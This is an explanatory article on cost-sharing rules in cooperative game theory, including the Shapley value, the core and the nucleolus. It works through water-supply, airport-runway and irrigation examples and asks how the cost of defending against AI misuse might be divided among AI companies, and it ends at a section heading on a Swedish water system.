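# Dividing the cost of defending against AI: Shapley values and other cost-sharing rules

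## A shared cost and the rules for dividing it

Cost sharing is the division of a single cost among parties who together cause it or use what it pays for, such as towns that build one waterworks or airlines that land on one runway. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of people or organisations can achieve jointly, has several rules for the division. The two best known are the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, and the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. Both rules use a list of costs to calculate one payment per party, but they rest on different ideas of fairness.

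The cost of defending society against misuse of artificial intelligence is a newer candidate for such rules. Defence cost means spending by governments, firms or the public to prevent or withstand harm that AI makes possible. Some of this spending appears in budgets, such as the item reported in October 2026 in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026), but not all of it does. For example, *Who Pays for Cyberwar?* (Blakeley, 2026) describes an attack that forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to disable online systems for pensions and benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham described the attack as "enabled by AI".

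Nobody can tell from the total cost of defence how much of it a single AI company caused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points of one operation. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. How much each developer adds to the cost of defence depends on whether the group, without that developer's model, would have given up, turned to a third model, or done the work by hand.

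### The companies that might share the bill

Four roles matter in dividing the cost. A frontier lab trains the most capable AI models and usually controls access to them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. An open releaser publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A host stores models for download or runs them on its computers for others. A deployer builds a model into a product or service that people use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for a company that stands between developer and user and adapts the model, while the EU's AI Act applies the word to the user.

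One company may hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) finds that some firms are active in all five layers of the AI supply chain, from computing hardware to applications. Roles also change over time. According to TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026), the maker of the coding tool Cursor began as a deployer, routing its customers' requests to other companies' frontier models. It later became a developer by further training Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights had been openly released. Anyone dividing a defence cost has to decide whether the parties are companies or roles, and the choice changes the shares, as a small example will show.

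### Three towns and a water supply

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, start from three imaginary neighbouring towns, A, B and C, each of which needs a fixed quantity of water. The towns can build separate works or join forces. Town B lies between the other two. The annual costs, in millions of dollars, are these:

| Towns served | Cost |
|---|---|
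| A | 6.5 |
| B | 4.2 |
| C | 1.5 |
| A and B | 10.3 |
| A and C | 8.0 |
| B and C | 5.3 |
| A, B and C | 10.6 |

Each town in the table is a player, meaning one of the parties among whom a cost is divided. A coalition is any group of players, including a single player or all of them. The cost function is the whole table, which lists the cost that would arise for each coalition if only its members were present. Three players form seven coalitions, so the cost function has seven entries. Each entry is the lowest cost of serving the coalition's members, whether jointly or separately. A and C gain nothing from a joint plant because B's territory separates them, so their entry of 8.0 is the sum of their separate costs, 6.5 and 1.5.

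A player's stand-alone cost is what it would cause or pay if no one else were present, which for B is 4.2. Its marginal cost is the rise in cost when it joins a given coalition, which depends on who is already in the coalition. B adds 3.8 to the cost of serving A, but only 2.6 to the cost of serving A and C.

Three separate plants would cost 12.2 in all, and one shared plant costs 10.6. The towns therefore save 1.6 by cooperating, but splitting the bill is difficult. One simple method is to divide it by population, but A would then pay 7.067, more than the 6.5 it would pay to supply itself. Dividing by water use would charge A even more, 7.420. A third simple method, leave-one-out, charges each town the amount by which the total would fall if that town alone were removed. A would then pay 5.3, B 2.6 and C 0.3, for a total of 8.2, which leaves 2.4 of the bill unpaid.

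### The Shapley value

Suppose that the towns sign up one after another and each pays the marginal cost of its own arrival. The payments now cover the whole bill, but a town's payment turns on its place in the queue. Shapley's remedy is to average over all possible queues. The Shapley value charges each player its marginal cost averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. Three towns can arrive in six orders:

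| Order of arrival | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| B, A, C | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| C, A, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| C, B, A | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 36.2 | 21.2 | 6.2 |
| Average | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 |

If the order is B, A, C, then B arrives first and pays its stand-alone cost of 4.2. A then raises the cost from 4.2 to 10.3 and pays 6.1. C raises it from 10.3 to 10.6 and pays 0.3. Every row adds up to 10.6, and so do the averages, apart from rounding.

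The general formula collects the orders in which a player has the same marginal cost. Let n be the number of players, s the number of members of a coalition S, and c(S) the cost of that coalition. Then

share of player i = sum, over every coalition S that contains i, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)].

The exclamation mark denotes a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S and before everyone else. For A, the fractions are one third for arriving first, one sixth each for arriving after only B and after only C, and one third for arriving last. A's share is therefore 6.5/3 + 6.1/6 + 6.5/6 + 5.3/3, or 6.033. Some cost functions allow a much shorter formula. One example is the cost of a runway whose length depends on the largest aircraft.

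The division also depends on who counts as a separate player. Suppose that A and B merge into one town and nothing else changes. Only two orders remain, and the merged town pays either 10.3 or 9.1, an average of 9.7. A and B paid a total of 9.567 as separate players, so the merger raises their bill by about 0.133 and lowers C's by the same amount. Similarly, the share of a company that is both a frontier lab and a deployer may depend on whether it counts as one player or two.

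### Shapley's conditions as claims about fairness

The case for averaging over queues rests on a theorem of Shapley's. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. Shapley's own text has three because it combines full division of the total and the treatment of players who contribute nothing into one condition (*Shapley value*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

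The shares add up to the total. In terms of fairness, this means the players are responsible for the whole cost and nobody else is responsible for any of it. That is hardly controversial for the towns, since no one else drinks the water. But attackers and careless software makers also drive up a defence bill, and if they are missing from the list of players, their part falls on the AI companies that are on it.

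Two players who add the same amount to the cost of every coalition pay the same. Wealth, profit and motive matter only to the extent that they change the cost. An open releaser with no revenue would pay as much as a rich frontier lab if both raised the defence cost identically, which some people will find fair and others harsh.

A player who adds no cost to any coalition pays nothing, because being able to pay does not make a player responsible for the cost. A company whose models only duplicate the risks of another company's models still pays, because it adds cost in the orders where it arrives before the other company.

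Additivity requires that shares add across separate costs. If the towns divide the cost of pipes and the cost of treatment as two bills, each town pays the same total as it would on one combined bill. Serrano considers this the condition with the least moral content and regards it as a mathematical convenience. That seems slightly too dismissive, because additivity prevents anyone from gaining by the way an accountant splits the books, which is a modest kind of fairness. It also rules out giving a town a lighter share of one bill in return for a heavier share of another, a trade that people negotiating packages often want.

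The three towns show why these conditions allow only one division. Their cost function combines the stand-alone costs of 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 with a saving of 0.4 whenever A and B are both present, a saving of 0.4 whenever B and C are both present, and a further saving of 0.8 when all three are present. C adds nothing to the saving between A and B, so C gets none of it. A and B are interchangeable within that piece, so each gets 0.2. By the same reasoning, B and C get 0.2 each from their joint saving, and each of the three towns gets 0.267 from the last piece. By additivity, each town pays its stand-alone cost minus its shares of the savings. A pays 6.5 − 0.2 − 0.267, B pays 4.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.267, and C pays 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.267, which again gives 6.033, 3.533 and 1.033. Every cost function can be broken up in this way, and the conditions determine how each piece is divided.

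*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982), a working paper that preceded a 1985 article, derives the Shapley value without additivity. It keeps only full division and equal treatment of equals, and adds strong monotonicity. Under this condition, if a player's marginal cost to every coalition is at least as high in one situation as in another with the same players, its share must be at least as high too. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions. This is probably the better argument for charging companies by the rule, because it bears on their incentives. If a company reduces the defence cost it adds to every group of other companies, its share cannot rise, even if its competitors' conduct changes at the same time.

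### The core

None of these conditions protects groups. A and B, for example, could object to any division that charges them more than 10.3 together, because they could build their own plant for that sum. The core is the set of divisions of the whole cost in which no coalition pays more than its stand-alone cost. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959. With a, b and c for the three payments, the core of the water example consists of all solutions to

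a + b + c = 10.6

a ≤ 6.5, b ≤ 4.2, c ≤ 1.5

a + b ≤ 10.3, a + c ≤ 8.0, b + c ≤ 5.3.

Each limit on what a pair of towns pays also sets a minimum for the third town. If A and B pay at most 10.3 of a total of 10.6, then C pays at least 0.3, which is C's leave-one-out cost. In the core, therefore, no group of towns subsidizes another or has a reason to leave. In the example, the core contains the Shapley value and every other division of 10.6 in which A pays between 5.3 and 6.5, B between 2.6 and 4.2, and C between 0.3 and 1.5.

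The core can be empty. The three limits on pairs add up to 23.6 and count every town twice, so the three towns' payments can total at most 11.8. If the joint plant had cost 12.0, no division would have met all the limits. In that case the towns would pay less in total by splitting up, with A alone and B and C together. A core can also be empty when cooperation is clearly worthwhile. Young and colleagues describe seven users who save 63 by acting together, while any five of them could save 48. The average saving is 9 per user, so under any division of the 63, some group of five receives 45 or less, which is below the 48 they could save on their own.

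The force of such a complaint depends on whether the group could really leave. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, grants that secession is often impossible but still treats the stand-alone cost as a meaningful reference point for fairness. AI companies cannot withdraw from the society that pays for defence, but each can object to a charge greater than the cost it would have caused if no other company existed. This standard may be impossible to meet, because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a risk may arise from the interaction of technologies that different firms supply. If two products were harmless separately and dangerous together, both stand-alone costs would be zero but the joint cost would be positive, so the core would be empty.

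### The nucleolus

Schmeidler (1969), in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, defined the nucleolus, a single division that exists whether or not the core is empty. The definition uses each coalition's margin, which is its stand-alone cost minus what its members pay. The margin is positive if the members pay less than they would by themselves and negative if they pay more. The nucleolus makes the smallest margin of any coalition, excluding the whole group, as large as possible. If several divisions tie, the tie is broken by making the second-smallest margin as large as possible, then the third-smallest, and so on until one division is left.

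For the three towns, the procedure ends after its first step. The towns save 1.6 in total, so the smallest individual saving can't exceed a third of that, or 0.533. Only equal savings reach this maximum. The pairs don't change this result, because their margins at equal savings are larger, at 0.667 for A with B and for B with C, and 1.067 for A with C. The nucleolus therefore charges A 5.967, B 3.667 and C 0.967.

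Pairs do matter in an example from *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019), in which three players divide a gain of 42 rather than a cost. Alone, each could secure nothing, but players 1 and 2 could secure 20 together, players 1 and 3 could secure 30, and players 2 and 3 could secure 40. An equal split of 14 each gives players 2 and 3 a total of 28, which is 12 less than they could get as a pair. Moving 10 from player 1 to player 3 gives 4, 14 and 24, and every pair then falls short by exactly 2. No other division is better for the worst-treated pair. The core is empty in this example, but the nucleolus always exists and is always a single division. When the core is not empty, the nucleolus lies inside it. Iñarra and colleagues compare the procedure to John Rawls's political philosophy, which puts the worst-off first, except that the procedure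 applies this to coalitions instead of persons.

### Why the two rules disagree

In the water example, the Shapley value and the nucleolus divide the savings slightly differently. The Shapley value gives B a saving of 0.667 and A and C 0.467 each, because both pairs that save anything by themselves include B. The nucleolus gives each town 0.533.

Different numbers reverse the pattern and widen the gap. Suppose that A and B could build a joint plant for 9.1 instead of 10.3, and B and C for 4.1 instead of 5.3, with everything else unchanged. B and either neighbour can now achieve the full saving of 1.6 together, so the third town adds nothing. Under the Shapley value, A pays 6.233, B pays 3.133 and C pays 1.233. This division is outside the core because A and B pay 9.367 together, although their own plant would cost 9.1. The core is now a single point, where A pays 6.5, B pays 2.6 and C pays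 1.5, and this point must also be the nucleolus. B takes the entire saving there because B can always threaten to replace one neighbour with the other.

Which answer is fairer depends on what one thinks of B's threat. The Shapley value gives A and C credit for the orders in which they arrive early enough to be useful to B. The nucleolus makes the strongest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, which here leaves A and C with nothing because B could partner with either. Serrano therefore presents the core as a prediction of what players will accept when they are free to regroup, and the Shapley value as a standard of what they deserve. If the players cannot regroup, B's threat is empty and the case for rewarding it is much weaker.

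Another weakness of the nucleolus is that it can lower somebody's payment when the total cost rises and every smaller coalition's cost stays the same. The increase may change which coalitions are worst treated, and adjusting the payments in their favour can reduce what one of the participants owes. This happened when Young and colleagues added a cost overrun to their calculations for a real Swedish water system. The Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, which rules out such reductions, but in the same Swedish case it charged one coalition more than its stand-alone cost.

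## An airport runway: a cost set by the largest user

Large aircraft need a longer runway than small ones, and a runway long enough for the largest also serves all the others at no extra cost. If construction is the only cost to divide, a coalition's cost is the stand-alone cost of the member that needs the longest runway. Game theorists call any problem with this kind of cost function an airport game, whether or not it involves an airport.

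Suppose aircraft 1, 2, 3 and 4 share a runway, and a runway for each alone would cost 8, 11, 13 and 18 respectively. A coalition's runway costs as much as the one its most expensive member would need alone, so a runway for aircraft 1 and 3 would cost 13, and one for any coalition that includes aircraft 4 would cost 18. The four stand-alone costs therefore determine the costs of all fifteen possible coalitions. In the water example, by contrast, the cost of a joint plant for two towns could not be calculated from the costs of their separate plants.

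### An equal split of each stretch

One way to divide the 18 is to cut the runway into stretches and split the cost of each stretch equally among the aircraft that need it:

| Stretch of runway | Cost | Aircraft that need it | Charge to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Aircraft 1 uses only the first stretch and pays 2. Aircraft 2 pays 3, aircraft 3 pays 4, and aircraft 4, which uses the whole runway, pays 9. According to Thomson, people often come up with this method on their own when they first see the problem.

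Littlechild and Owen (1973) showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* that the method gives exactly the Shapley value. Suppose the aircraft arrive in a random order, and each pays for whatever runway it needs beyond what earlier arrivals have paid for. Aircraft 1 doesn't need the second stretch, so it never pays for it. Whichever of aircraft 2, 3 and 4 arrives first pays for that stretch. Each is the first of the three to arrive in a third of all orders, so on average each pays a third of the stretch's cost of 3. The same reasoning works for every stretch.

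With n players in order of their stand-alone costs, c1 being the lowest, the general formula is

share of player i = c1/n + (c2 − c1)/(n − 1) + … + (ci − c(i−1))/(n − i + 1).

The four aircraft can arrive in 24 orders, but the formula gives the same shares with only four divisions. A real airport has thousands of landings, so listing every order would be impossible.

The division never charges a coalition more than its stand-alone cost. A coalition pays part of the cost of each stretch up to the point where its largest member stops, and nothing beyond that point. Aircraft 1 and 2 together pay 5, while a runway for them alone would cost 11. Aircraft 1, 2 and 3 together pay 9, against a stand-alone cost of 13. The division is therefore in the core, whatever the stretches cost.

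More generally, the Shapley value is in the core whenever the cost function is concave, meaning that a player's marginal cost never rises as the coalition it joins gets larger. This is true of every airport game. Here, aircraft 3 costs 13 by itself, adds 5 to the cost of serving aircraft 1, adds 2 to the cost of serving aircraft 2, and adds nothing once aircraft 4 is there. The cost function in the altered water example was not concave, since town A added 4.9 to the cost of serving B but 6.5 to the cost of serving B and C, and the Shapley value fell outside the core.

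### The nucleolus of the same runway

Calculating a nucleolus usually takes a series of optimisation problems, each nested in the one before. For a runway, Thomson gives a formula that yields the payments one at a time, starting with the smallest user:

x1 = the smallest of c1/2, c2/3, …, c(n−1)/n

x2 = the smallest of (c2 − x1)/2, (c3 − x1)/3, …, (c(n−1) − x1)/(n − 1)

and so on, until the largest user pays whatever remains. For the four aircraft, x1 is the smallest of 8/2, 11/3 and 13/4, which is 3.25. Then x2 is the smaller of 7.75/2 and 9.75/3, again 3.25, and x3 is 6.5/2, or 3.25 once more. Aircraft 4 pays the remaining 8.25.

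The charge of 3.25 balances the margins of two coalitions, where a coalition's margin is its stand-alone cost minus what its members pay. The first coalition is aircraft 2, 3 and 4. They need the full runway with or without aircraft 1, so their margin equals what aircraft 1 pays, and it rises only if aircraft 1 pays more. The second is aircraft 1, 2 and 3, which has a stand-alone cost of 13 and a margin that shrinks as its members pay more. If each of these three pays t, the two margins are t and 13 − 3t. They are equal at t = 3.25, and any other charge makes one of them smaller. Under the Shapley value, the smallest margin is only 2.

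| Aircraft | Stand-alone cost | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 8.25 |

Both rules charge aircraft 4 the whole 5 for the last stretch, which no other aircraft needs, but they divide the first 13 differently. The Shapley value favours the smaller aircraft, because it divides the cost of each stretch only among the aircraft that need it, and small aircraft need few stretches. The nucleolus favours the larger ones, because it gives weight to the complaint that a small aircraft contributes too little to a runway the larger aircraft would have needed anyway.

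For any set of costs, the nucleolus charges the smallest user at least as much as the Shapley value does. The smallest user pays c1/n under the Shapley value. Under the nucleolus it pays the smallest of several fractions, each with a numerator of at least c1 and a denominator of at most n. For the largest user, Thomson reports a theorem from *Shared irrigation costs* (Aadland and Kolpin, 1998). The Shapley value charges the largest user the most among all rules that meet three conditions: larger users pay at least as much as smaller ones, larger users save at least as much, and nobody's payment falls when stretches become more expensive. The nucleolus is one of these rules.

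The rules also differ in how one user's needs affect another's bill. If aircraft 3 came to need a runway costing 17 instead of 13, the total would stay at 18. The Shapley charges would become 2, 3, 6 and 7, with no change for aircraft 1 and 2. The nucleolus charges would become 3.67, 3.67, 4.83 and 5.83, an increase for aircraft 1 and 2. That increase is hard to defend to their owners, because neither their needs nor the total cost would have changed.

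Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker turned this into an argument for the Shapley value in 1992. Thomson's version of their theorem has two requirements: users with equal needs pay equal amounts, and a user's payment does not change if others with equal or greater needs come to need more. Only splitting the cost of each stretch equally among its users meets both. The second requirement is also practical, because an airport can work out aircraft 1's bill from the cost of a short runway and the number of users, without knowing how much runway the others need.

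### Dubey's justification

Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees–Revisited*, listed natural properties that a division of runway costs ought to have and proved that only the Shapley value has all of them. In Thomson's statement of the result, two properties are enough, provided that the payments cover the cost and no user pays less than zero or more than its stand-alone cost. The first is that users with equal needs pay equal amounts. The second is that a user's payment for several costs combined equals the sum of its payments for each, as long as those costs all rank the users in the same order.

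The proof splits the stand-alone costs of 8, 11, 13 and 18 into four simpler problems. In the first, all four aircraft need a facility that costs 8. In the second, only aircraft 2, 3 and 4 need a facility, which costs 3. In the third, only aircraft 3 and 4 need one, which costs 2, and in the fourth, only aircraft 4 needs one, which costs 5. In each problem, an aircraft that doesn't need the facility must pay nothing, and the others are equals, so they split the cost equally. Adding each aircraft's shares across the four problems gives 2, 3, 4 and 9.

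Additivity matters when an airport bills separately for land and materials, or adds a cost overrun to an earlier estimate. The proviso about ranking is necessary, though. In Thomson's example, two users have stand-alone costs of 1 and 2 at one facility and 2 and 1 at another. Each facility costs 2, so the two bills total 4. Each user's stand-alone costs add up to 3, and a single facility for those combined needs would cost only 3. Because the totals differ, no rule could make the payments match.

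A property that Thomson credits to Chun, Hu and Yeh (2012) may persuade people who find additivity too abstract. Under the Shapley value, for any two users, the departure of either would raise the other's payment by the same amount. No other rule that covers the cost has this property. For example, aircraft 4 would pay 9.67 instead of 9 if aircraft 1 left, and aircraft 1 would pay 2.67 instead of 2 if aircraft 4 left, an increase of 0.67 in both cases.

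### Birmingham Airport in 1968–69

In *Aircraft Landing Fees*, Littlechild and Thompson (1977) applied the model to Birmingham airport. They observed that most writing on airport prices dealt with congestion, although congestion was negligible at most airports. They instead proposed a "club principle", under which the types of aircraft that use a runway share its common costs. They used linear programming and game theory to examine how long a runway should be and which landing fees would be fair and efficient, and derived rules of thumb for fees from the Shapley value and the nucleolus. They then assessed the airport's investment and pricing for 1968–69. As far as they knew, their study was the largest numerical application of game theory at the time.

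The data survive in the software package AirportProblems, whose *Birmingham Airport data* (2025) covers eleven types of aircraft. It gives a total of 13,572 movements (take-offs and landings), although its separate counts of take-offs and landings add up to 13,752. For each type, it lists the number of movements, the average fee paid per movement, the maintenance cost per movement and an assumed capital cost. It also estimates what a movement was worth and what it would have cost to divert the aircraft elsewhere. Each player is a single movement rather than an airline or aircraft type. The package's worked example applies the sharing rules only to the capital cost, then adds each type's own maintenance cost. Readers can compare the resulting fees with those Birmingham charged for each type.

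Charges per movement behave differently from the charges in the four-aircraft example, because thousands of movements may share one stretch of runway and a handful may need the next. Here is an invented airport with three types:

| Type | Movements a year | Cost of the runway it needs | Shapley charge per movement | Nucleolus charge per movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | £60,000 | £5.99 | £8.00 |
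| Medium | 9,900 | £80,000 | £8.00 | £8.00 |
| Large | 20 | £100,000 | £1,008.00 | £1,000.40 |

Twenty large-aircraft movements pay for the last £20,000 of runway, so under the Shapley value each is charged about 126 times as much as a medium movement. The nucleolus barely lowers the charge for large aircraft. It makes the small and medium types pay for almost all of the first £80,000, and it charges them the same amount per movement although the small type needs less runway. Thomson notes that when there are many users, the nucleolus formula comes close to a plain average. It finds the group of smaller users with the lowest cost per head and charges everyone in the group that amount.

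British airports of the period used a simpler basis, aircraft weight, for at least some of their charges. In Hansard (1969), the record of debates in Parliament, a member complains that the charge for navigation services at certain airports had risen from 3 to 4½ shillings per 1,000 pounds of aircraft weight. Hansard's *air navigation services* lists Birmingham among the airports with such services, which cost £356,469 there in 1968–69. A charge by weight does not depend on how many other aircraft of the same size use the airport, so a rare type is charged no more than a common type of equal weight.

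In 1994, an off-peak landing at Birmingham cost £625 for a Boeing 737-200 and £4,460 for a 747-200, about seven times as much, according to Hansard's *airport landing charges*. At Gatwick, the charge for the 747 was about four times that for the 737. These figures can't be used to test the study's results, because they include navigation charges and date from a quarter of a century after the period it covers. But they suggest that airports were used to charging several times as much for large aircraft as for small ones, though not a hundred times as much.

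The club principle also has a limit at crowded airports, where charging airlines only a fair share of an old construction bill can leave far more of them wanting to land than the runway can take. Littlechild later stressed this limit. In a text that the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) published in 2016, he argued that take-off and landing charges at Heathrow and Gatwick were well below the level that would balance supply and demand, and below the cost of adding capacity.

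### Merging and splitting players

Birmingham's players could have been airlines instead of movements, and the choice matters. Return to the four aircraft, and let the largest user count as two equal users, each with a stand-alone cost of 18. This might happen if an airline with two large aircraft registered them under separate companies. The runway and its cost stay the same, but the Shapley value changes:

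| User | Largest user counts as one | Largest user counts as two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.02 |
| Largest, in total | 9 | 11.03 |

The two companies could save about 2.03 by merging, and the other three users would have to make up the difference. Under the Shapley value, a merger never raises the joint bill of two runway users, although it did raise the joint bill of towns A and B in the water example. Where m users share a stretch of runway, two of them together pay 2/m of its cost. If those two merge, they pay 1/(m − 1), which is less when anyone else shares the stretch and the same when no one else does.

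With these particular costs, the largest user happens to pay 8.25 under the nucleolus whether it counts as one user or two. If the smallest user counted as two instead, its total would rise from 3.25 to 5.20.

Guillermo Owen devised a variant of the Shapley value in 1977 for players who belong to larger units, such as aircraft that belong to airlines. It averages only over the orders in which the members of each unit arrive consecutively. In effect, it divides the cost first among the airlines and then among each airline's aircraft. Vasquez-Brage, van den Nouweland and Garcia-Jurado applied it to runways in *Owen's Coalitional Value and Aircraft Landing Fees* (1997), and Thomson reports that they found airlines gain by merging.

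Many airlines would also resent the Owen value because it treats each airline as a single player whose stand-alone cost is that of its largest aircraft. An airline that lands one jumbo jet a year owes as much as an airline that lands one every day. If the players are movements, the busy airline pays far more and a merger changes nobody's bill. Movements therefore seem the better choice for a runway, since they are easy to count and do not depend on who owns the aircraft. If tiers of AI capability took the place of runway lengths, a developer's share would similarly depend on whether the players were firms or models.

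### When needs respond to charges

The airport game takes each user's need as fixed. In practice, an airline can buy smaller aircraft if the charge for large ones is too high, so the rule may change the costs it divides. Thomson lists this among the extensions of the model and notes that it leads into the much larger literature on cost sharing.

The four aircraft show how Shapley charges can give an owner the wrong incentive. If aircraft 4 shrinks until it needs a runway costing only 13, its charge falls from 9 to 4. The airport also saves 5 by not building the last stretch, so the owner has the right incentive. But if aircraft 3 shrinks until it needs a runway costing only 11, its charge falls from 4 to 3, while the airport still has to build the whole runway for aircraft 4, whose charge rises from 9 to 10. The owner of aircraft 3 may give up a useful aircraft to save 1, even though the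 total cost hasn't fallen. In 1976, Littlechild and Owen proposed a partial remedy that adds each user's profit from the facility to the model, so that a designer can ask whether a user's need is worth meeting before dividing its cost.

The airport game also does not account for wear and tear, which grows with the number of users. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Transportation Problems* proposes the game for charging train operators, but only for the cost of building the line, which does not depend on how many trains run. Maintenance needs a different cost function.

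### Ranchers on irrigation ditches

An irrigation ditch has the same structure as a runway. Water enters at a headgate and runs past one ranch after another. The first rancher needs only the first section, while the last needs the whole ditch. Aadland and Kolpin asked ranchers in two Montana counties how they share the cost of clearing silt and debris, mending headgates and repairing banks (*Environmental Determinants of Cost Sharing*, 2001 working paper; journal article 2004). The ranchers or their predecessors had agreed on the rules themselves, usually without writing them down.

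Two mail surveys produced 270 usable responses, and the final sample had 94 ditches with more than one user, out of 155 in the state's records for the two counties. Aadland and Kolpin sorted the rules into two classes. Under an average rule, everyone pays at the same rate for the whole ditch, wherever their land lies. Under a serial rule, ranchers don't pay costs that arise downstream of their property. Serial rules include both the equal split of each section's cost, which is the Shapley value, and the practice of leaving each rancher to maintain the part of the ditch on their own land.

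Average rules were in use on 67 ditches and serial rules on 27. These counts are evidence against Aadland and Kolpin's earlier description of the serial rule, which Thomson repeats, as the standard way to share the cost of irrigation ditches. The survey may exaggerate the gap somewhat. Ranchers on 18 ditches disagreed about which rule their ditch used, and Aadland and Kolpin suggest that those near the headgate may never hear about repairs downstream and so mistake a serial rule for an average one.

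An average rule can produce a division outside the core. If the four aircraft were ranches along a ditch, an equal split would charge each of them 4.5. The first three would pay 13.5 in total for a ditch they could maintain for 13 without the fourth. Yet many ditches have kept such rules for decades, perhaps partly because the first section is often long. If that section cost 80 instead of 8, a serial rule would charge 20, 21, 22 and 27, and an equal split would charge everyone 22.5. The equal split would then be in the core and close to the serial charges, and ranchers might prefer it because it is easier to calculate.

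The statistical results fit this explanation. Aadland and Kolpin estimated how ten features of a ditch and its surroundings affect the probability of an average rule. The distance from the stream to the first ranch had one of the clearest effects. Increasing it from about one mile to two raised the probability by 20.6 percentage points, while an additional user raised it by 0.9 points. A serial rule was more likely where summer rain was heavier, which makes irrigation less valuable, and where the ditch had been extended at its far end since its early days. An extra mile of extension added about 4 points to the probability of a serial rule, which makes sense because the early users of such a ditch had the most to lose from paying for newcomers.

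Fairness does not fully explain which rule a ditch used. Average rules were more likely on ditches where more of the irrigated land lay towards the far end, even though an average rule costs ranchers near the headgate most on those ditches. Aadland and Kolpin infer that users at the far end voted for the rule that lowered their own bills.

Their model correctly classified 87 of the 94 ditches, or 93 percent, while guessing "average" every time would have been right for 71 percent. The model was tested on the same ditches it was fitted to, so it would probably do less well on other ditches, but the choice of rule clearly wasn't random. The arrangements also last. Aadland and Kolpin (2011), in *Equity Basis Selection*, found only one ditch in their sample whose users reported a recent change, and irrigators told them that many practices were more than a century old.

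One rancher's account shows in detail how a serial rule works. Four owners hold five shares in the ditch, and the last owner has two of them because he has more land. All five shares pay for repairs at the head of the ditch. Four shares pay below the first owner's headgate, three pay below the second, and the last owner looks after the end of the ditch himself. The rancher liked that owners have no say over work below their own headgates, and that the last owner can spend money on his section without asking anyone. This is the Shapley value with the last owner counted as two players. The same split would have cost the largest runway user an extra 2.03, but here it is a deliberate way to charge more to the owner who irrigates more land.

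Other ditches count users or acres instead of shares, and the 2011 article found that features of the setting explain which basis the users choose. Some ditches also branch, so no single user needs every section. Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, proved that the main results also hold for branching ditches. The equal split of each section is still the Shapley value and still lies in the core, and the justifications given by Dubey and by Moulin and Shenker still apply. In one of their examples, a section costing 12 leads to user 1 alone. A separate section costing 5 leads to user 2, and a further section costing 8 continues to user 3. User 1 pays only for the first section, which is 12. Users 2 and 3 split the 5 equally and user 3 also pays the 8, so user 2 pays 2.5 and user 3 pays 10.5.

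## A Swedish water system: seven methods compared

On a runway or an unbranched ditch, a coalition's cost depends only on the member that needs the most. In a regional water system with several lakes, wells and pipelines, someone has to estimate each coalition's cost separately, and the rules may then give cost shares that differ by millions.

### Dams on the Tennessee River

Engineers faced this problem before game theory existed. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency, built dams that each served navigation, flood control and power generation. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) describes how the agency divided the cost of its first three dams among these purposes, which were the players instead of towns or firms.

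In a 1942 study of the TVA, J. S. Ransmeier held that no participant or group of participants should pay more than its stand-alone cost. Young and colleagues point out that this anticipates the core. The study appeared two years before John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory.

*Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) describes two formulas that the TVA's engineers and economists considered. Both start by charging each player its separable cost, also called its leave-one-out cost. These charges usually fall short of the total. One formula splits the remainder equally, and the other splits it in proportion to the gap between each player's stand-alone cost and its separable cost.

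The separable costs-remaining benefits method (SCRB), which became common practice for multipurpose reservoirs in the United States, modifies the second formula. If a project is worth less to a player than its stand-alone cost, SCRB uses that lower value instead, because nobody would pay more for a project than it is worth to them. The gap between this figure and the player's separable cost is its remaining benefit, and

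charge to player i = separable cost of i + unallocated cost × (remaining benefit of i ÷ sum of all remaining benefits).

The 1943 article argued that the choice of formula matters less than it seems, because even a large change in the division of the common costs changes the players' shares of the total much less. That is true if separable costs make up most of the bill. In the Swedish case they made up 73 percent of it, but one group's highest game-theoretic charge was still nearly twice its lowest.

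### From 18 municipalities to six players

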